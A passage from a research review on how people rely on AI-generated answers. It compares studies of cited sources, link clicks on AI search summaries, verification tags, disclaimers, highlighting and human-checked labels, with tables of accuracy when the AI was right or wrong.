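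Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but did not open them gave the right answer 24.2% of the time. Some of this difference may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

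When Theta was wrong, people who had no sources were right 19.5% of the time, and people who had sources but ignored them did slightly better. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking.

### Why trust can rise while overreliance falls

Kim and colleagues found that fewer people adopted Theta's wrong answers when they saw sources. This does not conflict with the other two experiments, which measured a different outcome. Kim and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings when they saw sources. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised the rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Sources also made participants more confident in their own final answers.

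The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were also more useful. They were real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, and each question had a definite answer that a reader could hope to find there. Ding and colleagues' participants could see only a web address, which was sometimes random. Li and Aral's participants could open the references, but several of the queries in that study concerned disputed matters, such as whether gun control reduces crime, which one page is unlikely to settle.

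None of the three experiments measured how much readers rely on wrong answers whose citations are fabricated or don't support them. Kim and colleagues warn that such citations might increase overreliance by making an answer look more trustworthy. This seems likely, because a reader who opens one also gets little help in correcting the error. The experiments support only the conclusions that good sources help some readers avoid errors and that readers often fail to notice bad sources.

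### How often readers open cited links

People seem to open cited links even less often in ordinary use than in experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults. They made 68,879 different Google searches in a month, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without.

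Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading, so Pew's comparison does not prove that summaries reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this in an experiment with 1,065 US users in January and February 2026. A browser extension hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. For searches that triggered an overview, people averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when they could see it and 0.61 when they could not. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of these searches with the overview and 54% without it.

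These figures count unsponsored outside links anywhere on the results page, so clicks on the overview's own sources make up only part of the 0.38. The experiment shows that overviews reduce visits to websites in general, including pages a reader might have used to check the answer. Users with and without overviews were equally satisfied with their searches.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They clicked on an average of 0.36 outside links per conversation, and 70% of conversations led to no clicks. Many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the comparison is less reliable. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) discusses another experiment, published in August 2026. According to that experiment's title, AI in search sends fewer readers to publishers without improving users' experience.

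The lost visits do not seem to be just quick glances at a page. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports on an updated experiment that compared clicks from searches with and without summaries and found no measurable difference in how long people stayed on the websites or how often they went back to searching. The effect on web reading may also be growing, since AI search expanded rapidly worldwide in 2024 and 2025 (Aral, Li and Zuo, *The Rise of AI Search*, 2026).

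Some figures suggest much more checking. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports data from the research company GWI, in which 50% of daily AI Overview users click on sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. These figures appear to be self-reported, and they measure the share of users who click, not the share of answers that lead to a click. Someone who opens one source a month could count as a user who clicks, so the 50% is compatible with Pew's 1%.

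There is less evidence about chatbots. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) describes a court brief that quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying users "won't click" links and cites Microsoft data showing lower click rates in Bing Chat than in ordinary search. A brief argues one side's case, so it may omit less favourable evidence. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study in which chatbot users often took a familiar website name as a sign of reliability, and almost none asked the chatbot for evidence.

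How often people check also depends on the setting. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher on a video call. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. A person reading about a medical treatment may also check more often than someone looking up a film's release date.

At Pew's rate, if 1,000 people saw a summary with five links, about 10 would open one. If one link were fabricated and those 10 chose at random, about two would find out.

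## Whether verification tags change what readers do

A verification tag shows readers the result of an automated check, which saves them a click. Whether this helps depends on what they do next, especially when the result is wrong.

The closest tests of verification tags are the evaluation of PaperTrail, an interface that shows which claims match the source papers, and several experiments that showed people a language model's verdict. Studies of disclaimers, highlighting and a label on study materials show how people respond to signs of reliability or doubt, but not how they respond to a verdict on a single claim.

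### Lower trust without more editing

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested their interface on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. A chatbot answered questions about the papers.

Participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot for one draft and PaperTrail for the other. In the ordinary version, clicking on a sentence showed its source passage. PaperTrail splits the chatbot's answers into claims and compares them with claims from the papers. It marks claims in the answer that lack support and lists relevant claims from the papers, on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out.

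After each task, participants rated their trust in the language model from 1 to 7. The average was 4.22 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a significant drop of 0.44 standard deviations. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared each draft with the participant's final version, ignoring very common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

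A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is not a significant difference. Participants' confidence in their edited text did not change significantly either, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust is not enough to change behaviour. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, partly because PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score measured changes to the draft. A participant who doubted a sentence in the draft had to ask the chatbot about it, read the marks on the reply and go back to the draft. Marks on the draft itself might have had more effect.

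Participants were also short of time. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one admitted relying on the AI more because of it. The limit applied to both versions of the chatbot, so it would not have hidden a large difference between them. However, people who barely had time to edit could not show much change.

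The sample was too small to detect a modest change. Reliance scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29. If the correlation between each person's two scores was between 0 and 0.5, a difference would have to be at least about 0.15 to 0.20 for a study of 26 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If PaperTrail had led people to rewrite another tenth of the draft, this experiment would probably not have detected it. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because the slow system had kept them from engaging with the task.

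Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the final texts, so their study cannot show whether any extra editing improved them. A participant who rewrote correct sentences would have counted as less reliant. The drop in trust is also hard to interpret, because a short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain, so red cards would appear even beside an answer with no errors.

### When the model's verdict is wrong

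Two other experiments recorded whether people made the right decision. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals. For each article, an AI system had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible errors. In one case, they changed motion-activated cameras to drones with thermal cameras.

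Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. One group had the full article, a second saw only the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per decision | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
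|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. People who read the model's explanation accepted nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones. People who read passages were faster than those with the full article and caught about as many errors, but rejected more correct answers.

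Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a checker that approves almost everything. A better checker would give them fewer wrong explanations to believe.

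Participants did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the article or the passages. But the group with the explanation rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the article and 4.3 in the group with passages. A verification tag may similarly raise trust in the whole chatbot, including in claims that nobody checked.

All three groups were similarly accurate on short answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the model's explanation were significantly less accurate than those with the full article. An account of why an economy grew is more like a summary than a location, so the risk is probably greater for explanations than for isolated facts.

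Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a similar test with a checker designed to be accurate. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten passages from Wikipedia, judged the claim true or false and explained why. It was right about 78% of the claims.

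On average, people who saw ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim, while people who read the ten passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. People who saw neither were right 59% of the time. The table splits each group's results by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict on the claim, even for groups who did not see the explanation.

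| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

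People who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. A tag alone would have shown only "contradicted", leaving readers no explanation to check for mistakes.

Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that adding the passages significantly reduced overreliance, but their test does not support this. People shown both also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages, though the verdict may have influenced how they read them.

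In the last row of the table, participants read ChatGPT-generated arguments both for and against each claim. This made them more accurate on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong but less accurate on the others, because they no longer had a single verdict to follow and the arguments for the wrong side could be convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He ranked fifth, but the generated argument in favour gave his rank as third, and some participants believed it.

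Each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A model newer than GPT-3.5 would be wrong about fewer of these claims, but people might find its remaining errors at least as convincing.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, by Warren and colleagues, with a more encouraging result. All participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Neither kind of explanation increased overreliance.

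One likely reason is that these participants checked the evidence. About 64% opened both available passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources much less often. Warren and colleagues had asked their participants to check claims, which probably made them more careful than someone who only wants an answer. Every participant saw a verdict, so the study cannot show what effect the verdict had.

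### Disclaimers and highlighting

A chatbot can also warn readers in general terms or draw attention to part of an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such designs on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers deliberately chose advice that was often wrong.

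One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group's advice left out the final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They calculated

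appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, the ratio was 1.17 with ordinary advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer. With the disclaimer, people followed right advice 71% of the time instead of 66%, and wrong advice 44% of the time instead of 56%.

Highlighting also reduced how often people followed wrong advice on the LSAT questions, from 56% to 38%. But they followed correct advice less often too, down from 66% to 52%. Neither the drop for correct advice nor the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant. Leaving out the final answer had a similar effect.

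The disclaimer's success may be a fluke. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of the three designs with the ratio for ordinary advice four times, once on the LSAT questions and once for each of three ways of scoring the estimates. Only one of the twelve comparisons, for the disclaimer on the LSAT questions, was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve could easily appear by chance. The researchers also expect that people would learn to ignore a disclaimer attached to every answer.

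Participants judged their own decisions poorly. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly. A reader's feeling of having checked something is therefore a poor measure of whether a tag works, as it was in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' test of traceable numbers.

Highlighting can also make people less careful. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which language models highlight facts from the user's question in the same colour in both the question and the answer. The colours show where a fact came from, but not whether the reasoning is right.

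In one study, 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes for each. Some saw the answers with highlights, and the others saw the same text without them.

| Answers shown | Average time | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |
| Highlighted | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted more of the wrong answers. Their accuracy on wrong answers was about 17 points lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance if the two groups were about equal in size. The gain of about 6 points on right answers could easily be chance, since students' scores varied so much. Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlighting could still improve accuracy overall, because models are usually right. At the measured rates, it would do so if fewer than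 about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

Other highlighting is based on a factuality score, which is closer to a verification tag. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Do and colleagues found that highlighting answers by level of factuality made them easier to validate and raised trust compared with plain text. Marking claims lowered trust in PaperTrail and in Li and Aral's experiment with orange highlights. Both results could hold, since readers should trust an answer more when its marks are mostly favourable and less when they are mostly unfavourable. A change in trust doesn't show whether people accepted fewer false claims.

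### A label with a person behind it

A teacher can also check AI-generated text before anyone reads it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to generate podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions from the course documents. A teaching assistant the students knew checked and corrected everything. The materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Students had no comparable materials for the first half of the course, and the previous year's class had none for either half.

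The table gives average examination marks out of 50. Each class had 85 students.

| Class | First half of the course | Second half of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24, no materials | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| 2024/25, verified materials for the second half | 34.26 | 34.85 |

Marks for the second half rose by 0.73, while marks for the first half fell by 1.61. If both halves would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the materials were worth

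0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks

Most of this advantage comes from the fall in the other half. It is also sensitive to a few very low marks in the earlier class. Without the five weakest students, it shrinks to 1.56 marks and is no longer statistically significant. But the share of students scoring below 60% in the second half also fell, by 24.7 percentage points relative to the change in the first half, and this fall remained significant when Dang and Nguyen removed the weakest students.

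The study does not show that the label helped. Students received new podcasts and quizzes along with it, and these alone could have raised marks. Students might also have moved revision time from the first half of the course to the second. Researchers would have to give a second group the same materials unchecked to isolate the effect of verification, and a third group the checked materials without the label to isolate the effect of the label.

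A research assistant also talked to 36 students about the label. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to use the materials without ending their scrutiny. One student described becoming "more critical, not less". But another had been listening for mistakes and then "relaxed", and a third was glad to focus on understanding instead of fact-checking, so some students apparently checked less. Checking less was reasonable in a course where a competent person had corrected the material, but it would be overreliance if the tag were unreliable.

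Several students said they trusted the teaching assistant, not the AI. An automated tag gives readers no such person to trust, so they may respond to it differently. Dang and Nguyen warn that even a human checker's label can mislead if students still trust it after the checking has become careless. In this course, producing and checking each week's materials took about half an hour, which would be impractical for every answer a chatbot writes.

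### What readers infer from a missing tag

Tags on some claims can change what readers believe about the rest. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. These people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. People seem to assume that someone has checked everything and flagged whatever was wrong.

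Suppose an explanation contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong. A checker looks up 50 claims and correctly flags the 5 that are wrong. If the interface displays only warnings, the reader sees 95 claims without a mark. The warnings help with 5 errors, but a reader who assumes that all 95 unmarked claims passed a check may find it harder to notice the other 5 errors, which are among the 50 unchecked claims.

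Pennycook and colleagues also found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they added "verified" marks to some true headlines, presumably because an unmarked headline no longer looked as if it had passed a check. This supports tagging verified claims as well as contradicted ones, and an "unchecked" tag would be clearer still.

The effect does not appear in every setting. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found a side effect that its authors think may combine an implied truth effect with a misunderstanding of the label. They contrast this with Altay and Gilardi's study of AI labels on headlines, which found no such spillover. The image study also found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying image was labelled. The labels marked images as AI-generated and did not mark anything as false, so people may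 have read more into them than the researchers intended.

There is less evidence about the implied truth effect in longer texts. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies in web pages. One participant worried that people would assume the text without highlights was fine, but that is one person's opinion rather than a measurement. The experiments by Martin-Boyle, Irons, Si and their colleagues did not measure the effect, so they do not show how strong it is in AI answers. A direct test would be to show two groups the same AI answer containing a false, unmarked claim, tag the surrounding claims for only one group, and compare how many people in each group believed the false claim.

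### Designs that improved decisions

A design that only makes people more cautious will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. A better design reduces both kinds of error. For each experiment, the table shows the change in correct decisions, in percentage points, when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The figures for Kim and colleagues are for answers without an explanation, and those for Bo and colleagues are for the LSAT questions.

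| Design and comparison | Study | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources instead of none | Kim and colleagues | +6 | +10 |
| Passages instead of nothing | Si and colleagues | +18 | +5 |
| Arguments for both sides instead of nothing | Si and colleagues | +12 | +7 |
| Disclaimer added to advice | Bo and colleagues | +5 | +12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting added to advice | Bo and colleagues | −14 | +18 |
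| Passages instead of the full article | Irons and colleagues | −7 | +7 |
| Highlighted facts instead of plain text | Nguyen and colleagues | +6 | −17 |
| Verdict and explanation instead of nothing | Si and colleagues | +26 | −14 |
| Model's explanation instead of the full article | Irons and colleagues | +7 | −33 |

The first four designs improved decisions in both columns, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is strongest for sources and passages because the same pattern appeared in two separate experiments. Passages let readers judge the evidence for themselves instead of encouraging them to accept someone else's verdict.

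Passages take longer to read than ChatGPT's explanations. At the speeds in Si and colleagues' experiment, checking 20 claims would take about 50 minutes with ten passages per claim and about 20 minutes with ChatGPT's explanations. Readers in Irons and colleagues' study took about half a minute per answer with three paragraphs, but those answers were also easier to check. A practical design might show one or two relevant passages for each important claim.

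Showing a verdict beside the passages may not give readers the benefits of both. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had both did better than those with passages alone when ChatGPT was right (87% against 79%) and worse when it was wrong (43% against 54%), though neither difference was statistically significant. A designer could instead ask readers to judge the passage before seeing the verdict. Bo and colleagues suggest that answering a question before seeing advice makes people think harder, but everyone in their experiment answered first, so they could not measure how much it helped.

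The best choice depends on how often the AI is wrong, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Suppose people judge 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and behave as they did in Irons and colleagues' experiment.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Correct answers rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages | 10 | 150 |
| Model's explanation | 30 | 18 |

People with the model's explanation would make 48 mistakes in total instead of 160, but they would accept three times as many wrong answers. The explanation would probably be better for checking a list of film release dates. The passages would be safer for drug doses, because accepting a wrong answer could injure a patient, while rejecting a correct one may only mean that someone has to look it up again.
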